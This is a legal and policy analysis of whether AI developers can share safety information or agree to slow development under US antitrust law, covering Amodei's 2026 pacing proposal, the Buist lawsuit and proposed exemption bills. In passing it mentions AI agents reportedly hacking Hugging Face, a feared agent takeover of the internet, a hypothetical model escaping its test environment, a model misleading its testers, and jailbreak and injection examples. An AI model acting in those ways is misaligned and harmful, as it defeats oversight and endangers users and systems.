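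A developer that wants to warn everyone quickly could also publish the warning. Publication suits a test score better than an unfixed software flaw, because people can't misuse a model they can't access. Some details would still have to stay private. Gray Swan keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, even by accident, and questions about weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Publishing only the score would avoid both risks, give customers and small developers the same information as the largest rivals, and remove much of the antitrust concern about an exclusive exchange.

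The developer may have a commercial reason not to publish the score. Customers who read that a much better model is coming may stop buying the current one, and a headline about weapons could frighten investors. Sending the score privately to four rivals avoids both problems, but neither is a safety reason for keeping it from customers.

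## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver on the pace of AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, asked the US government to let AI developers hold safety talks as part of a plan to slow down together. An agreement to delay their next models would go beyond sharing information, such as a warning about a dangerous test result, because it would restrict what customers can buy. The cyber precedents don't help developers with that kind of agreement.

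### What Amodei asked for

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

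His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

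*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would only change who was in front. The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This position is reasonable for a company in a race, but it creates the legal difficulty, because a developer that will slow down only if its rivals do needs some assurance from them, and that assurance may amount to an agreement.

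A waiver for conversations would also cover less than the plan requires, since developers would need further protection to adopt any limits on progress they discussed. If the waiver came from the federal antitrust agencies, it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. It would not apply in Europe either, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

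### OpenAI's answer

Amodei's main rivals responded within a day. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access, Constantin reports. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

They had some political encouragement. In a letter dated September 4 and posted on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called on leading developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe. But the letter has no legal force, so it would not protect a company that followed its advice.

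On September 14, Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of consistent safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he saw no need for a waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent.

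Altman and Amodei could both be right, because safety work includes much more than slowing development. Developers don't need a waiver to let evaluators in, and the 2014 reasoning already supports sharing attack data. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

The airline comparison supports sharing safety information but not a joint slowdown. Airlines can warn one another about a faulty engine part, while a government agency decides whether to ground the aircraft. If airlines agreed among themselves to cut flights by a fifth, their record of sharing safety reports would not be a defense. Lehane's reported remarks do not make clear whether the three AI companies had discussed release dates or the pace of development, which an antitrust lawyer would most want to know.

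### Doubts in Washington

The officials who would have to support a waiver were sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity, noting that they were asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. President Trump had already dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax".

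The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, which is considerably more than the narrow waiver Amodei described. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics outside government, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

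The companies would gain financially from coordinating. Suppose four developers each spend $4 billion on a new model every six months, because any that skipped one would lose customers to the others. If all four agree to release one model a year, each saves $4 billion a year and keeps its customers, who wait twice as long for an improvement. The developers would save this money even if their fears about safety were sincere. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that no company would suffer for being careful, but customers would also be unable to leave a slow developer for a faster one.

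The "moat" charge is weaker, at least against a slowdown alone, because developers outside the agreement could catch up while the leaders waited. The agreement would protect the leaders only if it also held back everyone else, for example through safety standards that small companies couldn't afford to meet.

A company can consistently want both regulation and an exemption if it thinks regulation will come too late, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. Antitrust law treats both requests very differently from a private deal between competitors. They may lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Felstead adds that if Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy.

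### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement, and a jury trial.

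The alleged harm is lower quality at the same price. Suppose an agreement delays a better model for subscribers paying $20 a month from January to April. If the improvement is worth $5 a month to each subscriber, each loses $15 over the three months. For 10 million subscribers, that comes to $150 million, or $450 million once damages are tripled. The plaintiffs would have to prove when the better model would have arrived without the agreement, which is much harder than comparing two prices.

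The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements, arguing that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance and Lehane's briefing as confirmation. Stan reports that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They also argue that the companies' request for a waiver showed they understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one showed their intent.

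The waiver request is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Careful companies ask whether a plan is legal before carrying it out, and the Department of Justice's review program depends on their doing so. If courts treated such questions as admissions, companies would have a reason to stop asking.

The plaintiffs object to competitors making the decision themselves. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, even said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

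None of the four companies immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment on September 19. As of early December, there appeared to be no public report of their formal answers or of any ruling, so the allegations remained untested.

### Why the cyber rules do not reach a slowdown

In the 2014 Statement, the agencies thought sharing threat information was unlikely to reduce innovation, but an agreement to slow development would be intended to reduce it. The Statement also covers only information sharing, so it would not protect the agreement even if the developers exchanged only technical data while negotiating.

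The 2015 Act protects companies that exchange or provide "defensive measures" for a computer system. The definition includes actions that prevent a cyber threat, so a developer might argue that it covers postponing a dangerous model, but the Act doesn't protect a promise to keep a product off the market. Talks about when each company will release its next model would also fall within the Act's exclusion for future competitive planning.

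### Safety as a defense: *Professional Engineers*

Without an exemption, the developers would have to defend a slowdown under ordinary antitrust law, where the main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee. The society argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, careless designs and endanger the public.

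The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court applying the rule of reason doesn't consider whether competition is good for a particular industry, because Congress has already decided that it is. The trial court had made no finding on whether bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court didn't think it needed one.

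AI developers who agreed to slow down would make a similar argument, that competition pushes them to release models before they are safe. A court might not apply the rule of reason, since it could treat the slowdown as an output restriction and condemn it per se.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that advanced AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of the people at risk have no dealings with the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test. However, a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer. The difference is mainly scale, and a court that excused the agreement because the danger was so large would still be weighing safety against competition.

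A narrow agreement is more likely to survive antitrust review if it benefits competition. Suppose hospitals won't buy any AI system because they can't tell which ones are safe. Developers could agree on a common test and publish the results, then compete on price, features and release dates as before. Hospitals would have more products to choose from, and a court applying the rule of reason can count that as a benefit. One of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested that a standard-setting organization might address safety concerns within existing law. The argument is much weaker for an agreement not to launch before June, because customers get less and the developers stop competing on speed.

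### From a warning to a common delay

Sharing can turn into an agreement by small steps. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models until someone has found a remedy. Felstead's view of the legal risk depends on what the companies promise:

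| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement to pause |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | More defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The developers promise one another to pause | High, with a risk of per se condemnation |

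Commitments and checks make a pause effective by assuring each developer that its rivals have stopped. They would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement.

A warning can lead to the same result even without a formal scheme. Suppose developer A tells B and C on Monday that its new model broke out of a test environment, and by Friday all three have postponed their launches. This parallel conduct doesn't prove an agreement, because B and C each have a good reason to check their own models first.

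But if C's model passes every test the following week, C could launch while A and B are still making repairs and win some of their customers. If C waits instead, and all three launch on the same day in March, its own interests no longer explain the delay very well. C might still be acting alone, perhaps because it distrusts its tests or fears bad publicity, but that would be much harder to believe if C had sent A a message saying it would "hold until everyone is ready."

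To find an agreement, a court needs evidence that the companies committed themselves to a common plan, not just that they acted alike. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a case based on parallel conduct cannot proceed unless the plaintiffs allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. But the companies need not have signed anything or met in private. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and demanded the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Court inferred an agreement, although nobody had testified that they discussed the demands with each other.

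The *Buist* plaintiffs can compare Amodei's essay to that letter, since he made his proposal where all his rivals would see it. But the cinema chain demanded specific terms, and the distributors carried them out. Amodei's three steps included no release date or rate of progress, and "Dario is right" is an opinion, not a promise to delay. Altman's promise about evaluators was more definite, but it doesn't restrict what OpenAI can sell. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra that September and a newer version by December. These releases don't disprove the allegation, because the companies could still have released models more slowly than they otherwise would have.

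The several weeks of private work Lehane described may help the plaintiffs more, because it gave the companies a chance to agree on something specific. If the judge allows the case to proceed, the plaintiffs could demand records of those talks, including any safety information the companies exchanged. A message that mentioned both a dangerous result and a six-week delay would then be evidence in the lawsuit, even if the sender had meant it only as a warning.

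## Proposals for AI guidance or an AI exemption modelled on the cyber rules

Well before the 2026 waiver request, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on "permissible AI industry safety coordination" in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on information policy. It was asking them to explain current antitrust law rather than change it. Scholars and members of Congress have since proposed going further, and some have borrowed the wording of the 2015 Act.

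### Felstead's options

Felstead offers four proposals as starting points for discussion. Congress would have to pass the first two, while the agencies could act on the other two without Congress.

| Proposal | What it would protect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI clause in the 2015 Act, or a new statute like it | Sharing information about AI risks, against private plaintiffs as well as the government | A bill is before both houses of Congress |
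| A wider National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint safety research, and some pauses in development | Apparently no bill |
| New collaboration guidelines with an AI safe harbor | Whatever the agencies list, but only against the agencies | The agencies have collected comments |
| Business review letters | One described plan, against the Department of Justice | The Department reopened the program in July |

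The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies of their venture and later lose an antitrust lawsuit pay only actual damages rather than triple damages. Felstead thinks the Act probably covers developers who jointly design attack tests or exchange technical benchmarks.

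The Act protects only ventures that companies carry out under contract. Just Security considers this a serious obstacle because formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving research. An engineer who finds a dangerous jailbreak can't wait for lawyers to draft a contract. The objection is weaker for members of the Frontier Model Forum, who have already signed an information-sharing agreement. The Act also excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

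Restoring the old collaboration guidelines word for word would help very little. Their general safety zone applied to companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Their research safety zone required at least three other independent research efforts that could replace the joint one. If all the leading developers joined an exchange, there might be no comparable effort outside it. Felstead concedes this, so he wants new guidelines that mention AI safety, or a separate statement like the 2014 one.

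When asked for a business review letter, the Department of Justice can say that it does not presently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say. Felstead suspects that developers fear the last answer, which would leave them as uncertain as before and might attract an investigation. He suggests that the Department could invite developers to apply.

### Routes that are already open

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, counts four existing routes to joint safety work, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Felstead and the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce between them mention five that need no new law:

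| Route | Protection | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Research venture under the 1993 Act | Rule of reason, and single damages after notice | Receives the notice |
| Standard-setting organization | The same, for the organization's work on standards | Receives the notice |
| Business review letter | The Department of Justice's present intentions | Reviews one plan |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC's view of one plan | Reviews one plan |
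| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defense against antitrust claims | The president approves the agreement |

These routes suit work that developers can plan, such as writing a common test for weapons knowledge, better than urgent warnings, because a review often takes months. Felstead mentions the Defense Production Act only as a subject for future research, but it comes closest to an exemption because it could also defeat a private lawsuit. The Act is meant for agreements that help provide for national defense, so it fits defenses against weapons and cyberattacks better than it fits work such as research on models that flatter their users.

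### The new collaboration guidelines

The agencies took comments on new guidelines from February 23 to April 24, 2026. Several commenters who wrote about AI wanted a safe harbor, but they proposed different limits for it.

Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, argued in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that the greatest risk was discouraging useful cooperation. He wants the agencies to allow developers to coordinate on signs of misuse, safety tests and technical safeguards. The safe harbors he proposes would not cover competitively sensitive information that is "unnecessary to the collaboration". They could therefore cover sensitive information that a warning needs, such as an unreleased model's score on a weapons test.

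The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) also supports safe harbors for AI evaluation and for sharing information about misuse. But it wants the agencies to remain highly suspicious of companies that share future plans for prices, output or innovation. An unreleased model's score on a weapons evaluation also reveals where the company's innovation is heading, so an agency that followed both recommendations would have to decide which one applied to that score.

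In a comment dated May 21, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for the widest protection. Its proposed safe harbor would extend to sharing information about hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, and "model drift". It also wants the agencies to update the 2014 Statement for AI. An update could usefully confirm that jailbreaks count as threat data. Protection for sharing information about hallucinations is harder to justify. Customers pay for accuracy, so sharing methods for reducing errors raises the copying problem.

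FTC chair Andrew Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old collaboration guidelines in 2024, which Felstead took as a sign that new ones might be welcome. Ferguson's later doubts about AI companies are consistent with that vote, since he could favor general guidance on collaboration and still oppose an exemption for agreements to limit development.

In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel, which includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations, what the guidelines should address. Several members wanted safe harbors restored, and one wanted the agencies to revive the 1996 rules on price and cost surveys. In November the panel was still discussing guidance as something the agencies might issue.

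### How the AI exemption bill developed

By May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, whose authors later advised the sponsors of the current bill, had drafted an AI exemption modelled on the 2015 Act. Its short clause would have protected sharing information about a "frontier model risk". The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains a longer version, which Representative Bob Latta offered as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. On July 23 he and three other lawmakers introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in both houses.

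| | Institute's draft, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 | Current bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required purpose | Preventing, investigating or mitigating a model risk | Good faith, and exclusively AI security | The same |
| Joint delays | Main clause covers only information and assistance | Sharing information to coordinate a delay, after notice to both agencies | Agreeing on a delay, after notice to the Department of Justice |
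| When the government can seek to stop conduct that meets the required purpose | When it is anticompetitive | When either agency finds it unreasonably anticompetitive | When it is likely to increase AI security risks overall |

The last row shows an important change. Suppose developers exchange weapons scores, two of them postpone a price cut as a result, and they can prove that they shared the scores only for safety. Under the 2025 draft, the government could still ask a court to stop the exchange because it harmed competition. Under the current bill, the government would have to show that the exchange made AI more dangerous, a test unrelated to prices.

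The U.S. Senate bill covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI. It defines the information it protects much more loosely than the 2015 Act does. Under the Act, a cyber threat indicator must be "necessary to describe or identify" a listed item, while the bill protects any information or assistance "relating to" a covered risk. A developer could argue that this includes nearly everything it knows about a dangerous model, apart from prices and costs.

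The sponsors compensate with a strict purpose test. A company must prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. This test could be hard to meet in the main use the sponsors have in mind. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of the bill from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, presents it chiefly as a response to Chinese distillation. A developer that stops distillation also protects its sales. It could argue that preventing the copying is the covered purpose and the extra revenue is only a result, but a plaintiff would ask for internal emails to test that claim.

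The company might have to hand over documents because the exemption is an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to prove. A judge usually can't settle a dispute about motive until both sides have exchanged documents. The 2015 Act, by contrast, requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over authorized sharing. An AI developer could therefore go through two years of costly litigation before winning under the new bill, so the exemption would not give its lawyers the reassurance they want.

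The bill has support from both parties. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Google, the advocacy group Encode AI and the health industry's threat-sharing center also support it. Google would be one of the main beneficiaries, but the center's members are mostly potential victims of AI-assisted attacks.

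Its sponsors have also tried to attach it to the defense bill. According to the Congressional Record, Schiff and Senator Jim Banks filed their text as an amendment, but the Senate did not vote on it at that point. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. As of early December, there appeared to be no public confirmation that the final text would include an exemption.

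### A sample AI clause

The current bill leaves out two parts of the 2015 Act's structure, the exclusion for future competitive planning and the end date. An invented clause that keeps both makes the drafting problem easier to see:

Under an AI exemption modelled on the cyber rules, two or more private entities would not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging an AI safety indicator for an AI safety purpose. An AI safety indicator would be information necessary to describe or identify [definition]. An AI safety purpose would be protecting people or computer systems from serious harm that an AI model causes or helps someone to cause. The exemption would not permit price fixing, market division, monopolization or boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists, or information regarding future competitive planning. It would expire after five years.

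The proposal's scope depends almost entirely on the words in the brackets. A narrow definition might be "an input or method that a person uses to defeat an AI model's safeguards". A broad one might be "any capability, behavior or weakness of an AI model that could contribute to serious harm". The table applies both definitions to five pieces of information. The last column gives the result if a court reads "future competitive planning" to include facts that reveal a company's plans.

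| Information | 2015 Act | Narrow clause | Broad clause | Broad clause with a wide planning exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a web page that makes a model leak a user's files | Very probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A prompt that gets poison instructions from a model on sale | Probably not | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A finding that an unreleased model misleads its testers | Probably not | Not covered | Covered | Probably not |
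| An unreleased model's score on a weapons test | Almost certainly not | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The date that model goes on sale | Not covered | Not covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |

The narrow clause adds only the poison prompt to what the 2015 Act probably covers. Developers can already defend sharing that prompt under the 2014 reasoning. The clause would still usefully protect them from private lawsuits, but it would not help with the warnings that worry their lawyers most.

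The broad clause covers capability information, including those warnings. Under it, a developer could send its rivals the weapons score of every model in training, each time with a sincere safety purpose. It might even defend sending the launch date, since rivals and the public need to know when the danger will arrive. The word "necessary" gives a court some grounds to object to the exact date, because "within the next few months" may be enough to describe the danger.

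### Whether the planning exclusion swallows the protection

If the court reads the exclusion widely, the broad clause would protect only the same two prompts as the narrow one, plus findings about models already on sale, which developers often publish anyway. The exclusion would therefore remove most of what Congress gained by choosing the broad definition. This is a realistic risk because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

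If the court reads the exclusion to cover only decisions, such as a launch date or a planned price, the protection still applies, but it covers the score too. Neither reading separates the warning from the commercial information, because the score contains both.

Congress could write a more precise exclusion that covers release dates, planned features and exact scores for unreleased models, but lets a developer say that a model has crossed a danger threshold that the developers published in advance. This would work for dangers that developers expect and can measure, but poorly for unexpected ones, such as a model finding a new way to mislead its testers, because nobody would have set a threshold for them.

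An exemption could also borrow the National Cooperative Research and Production Act's test for cost information and let a developer share a sensitive fact when the warning reasonably requires it. But two lawyers could easily disagree about whether rivals reasonably need a score, and an exemption is meant to let an engineer send the warning without consulting a lawyer.

The current bill avoids the problem by having no planning exclusion. In the earlier invented message about a 65% weapons score, a six-week delay and an 8% rise in costs, the bill would exclude only the cost increase. Whether it covered the score and the delay would depend on the developer's motive. A motive test is a weak safeguard for competition, because an honest warning can also help a rival put off a price cut. The bill requires recipients to limit other uses of the information, but such limits work poorly for a fact like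 a launch date.

An expiry date would force Congress to revisit the definitions, which may be out of date by 2031 if they are written in 2026, because AI changes quickly. But if Congress added an AI clause to the 2015 Act, as Felstead suggests it might, the clause would expire with that Act, which has already lapsed twice. A wider AI proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would reduce this risk by extending the Act through fiscal 2035, Roll Call reports, but it is controversial because it would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

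### The case that current law is enough

The best-known evidence against an exemption is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of its antitrust experts, published on November 17, 2026. The Chamber asked how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree "that safety requires slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". It offered two possible answers, that existing principles are enough or that an exemption or guidance is needed.

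The Chamber quotes seven respondents. Two opposed an exemption and did not ask for guidance, four wanted guidance but no exemption, and one said "an exemption or guidance" was needed for explicit coordination. Some of those who wanted guidance favored a business review letter, though one had doubts about how well today's agencies would perform.

The question was about slowing or coordinating releases, not about information sharing alone. An expert could oppose an exemption for joint delays and still accept one for exchanging jailbreaks, so the replies are stronger evidence against the part of the bill that permits joint delays than against the part on information sharing. But some of the reasons apply to both parts. One expert said US antitrust law has long disfavored exemptions, and another expected Congress to write a bad one.

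Felstead and Just Security are both concerned that companies won't risk a lawsuit even where they would probably win. Just Security cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious company lawyers would not let ordinary employees cooperate much with rivals unless the government provided guidance or a safe harbor. Just Security adds that delay is harmful. The Forum's executive director testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped to cut the lead to 4 to 6 months.

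These arguments support guidance more clearly than an exemption. The Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks under current law, so antitrust worries have not stopped sharing altogether. Without waiting for Congress, the agencies could issue a statement covering jailbreaks and signs of distillation, which would answer many of the lawyers' questions. If companies still refused to share for fear of private lawsuits, Congress would have better evidence that they need an exemption.

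### The fear of entrenching the largest developers

The Trump administration's "moat-digging" charge was about a joint slowdown, but an exemption for information sharing could also favor large companies. Suppose four big developers each spend $5 million a year looking for jailbreaks and share what they find. Each benefits from $20 million of research. A startup outside the group would have to spend four times as much as any of them to make its model equally safe.

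Just Security replies that the bill would protect small developers too. Ten startups could legally form their own exchange, but if each can afford only $200,000 of research, they will have $2 million of research to share. The bill does not require an exchange to admit anyone, and a startup that complained of a boycott would have to show more than that the exchange had strict entry rules.

A group that shares tests can also gradually turn them into an entry requirement for the whole market, the kind of safety standard that worried one of the Chamber's experts. Congress could reduce both problems by protecting only exchanges that admit every qualified developer or pass urgent warnings to outsiders. Exchanges would still need some freedom to refuse applicants who couldn't keep a working attack secret.

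### Regulation and government-run talks

Some critics think the exemption addresses the wrong problem. One of the Chamber's experts wrote that major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to make AI safe, and that the best policy was to regulate in advance. In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

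Audits and public reports avoid much of the antitrust problem because they don't give rivals information that customers lack. But they can't fully replace sharing, because an annual audit comes too late to warn other developers about a jailbreak discovered this morning. Regulation also has to pass Congress, where an earlier draft from the same two lawmakers met opposition from both sides. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

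Other proposals would involve the government in the companies' discussions. Hanley and Rao call the exemption request a ruse but set out a way to structure safety talks. A bipartisan bill of October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal technical guidance, develop advice on distillation. The bill would also convene companies to work on cyber defense (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

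An official at a meeting can stop a discussion that turns to launch dates. But neither the official's presence nor government sponsorship of an AI-ISAC exempts the companies from antitrust law, so each company would still have to decide on its own what to do with the information.
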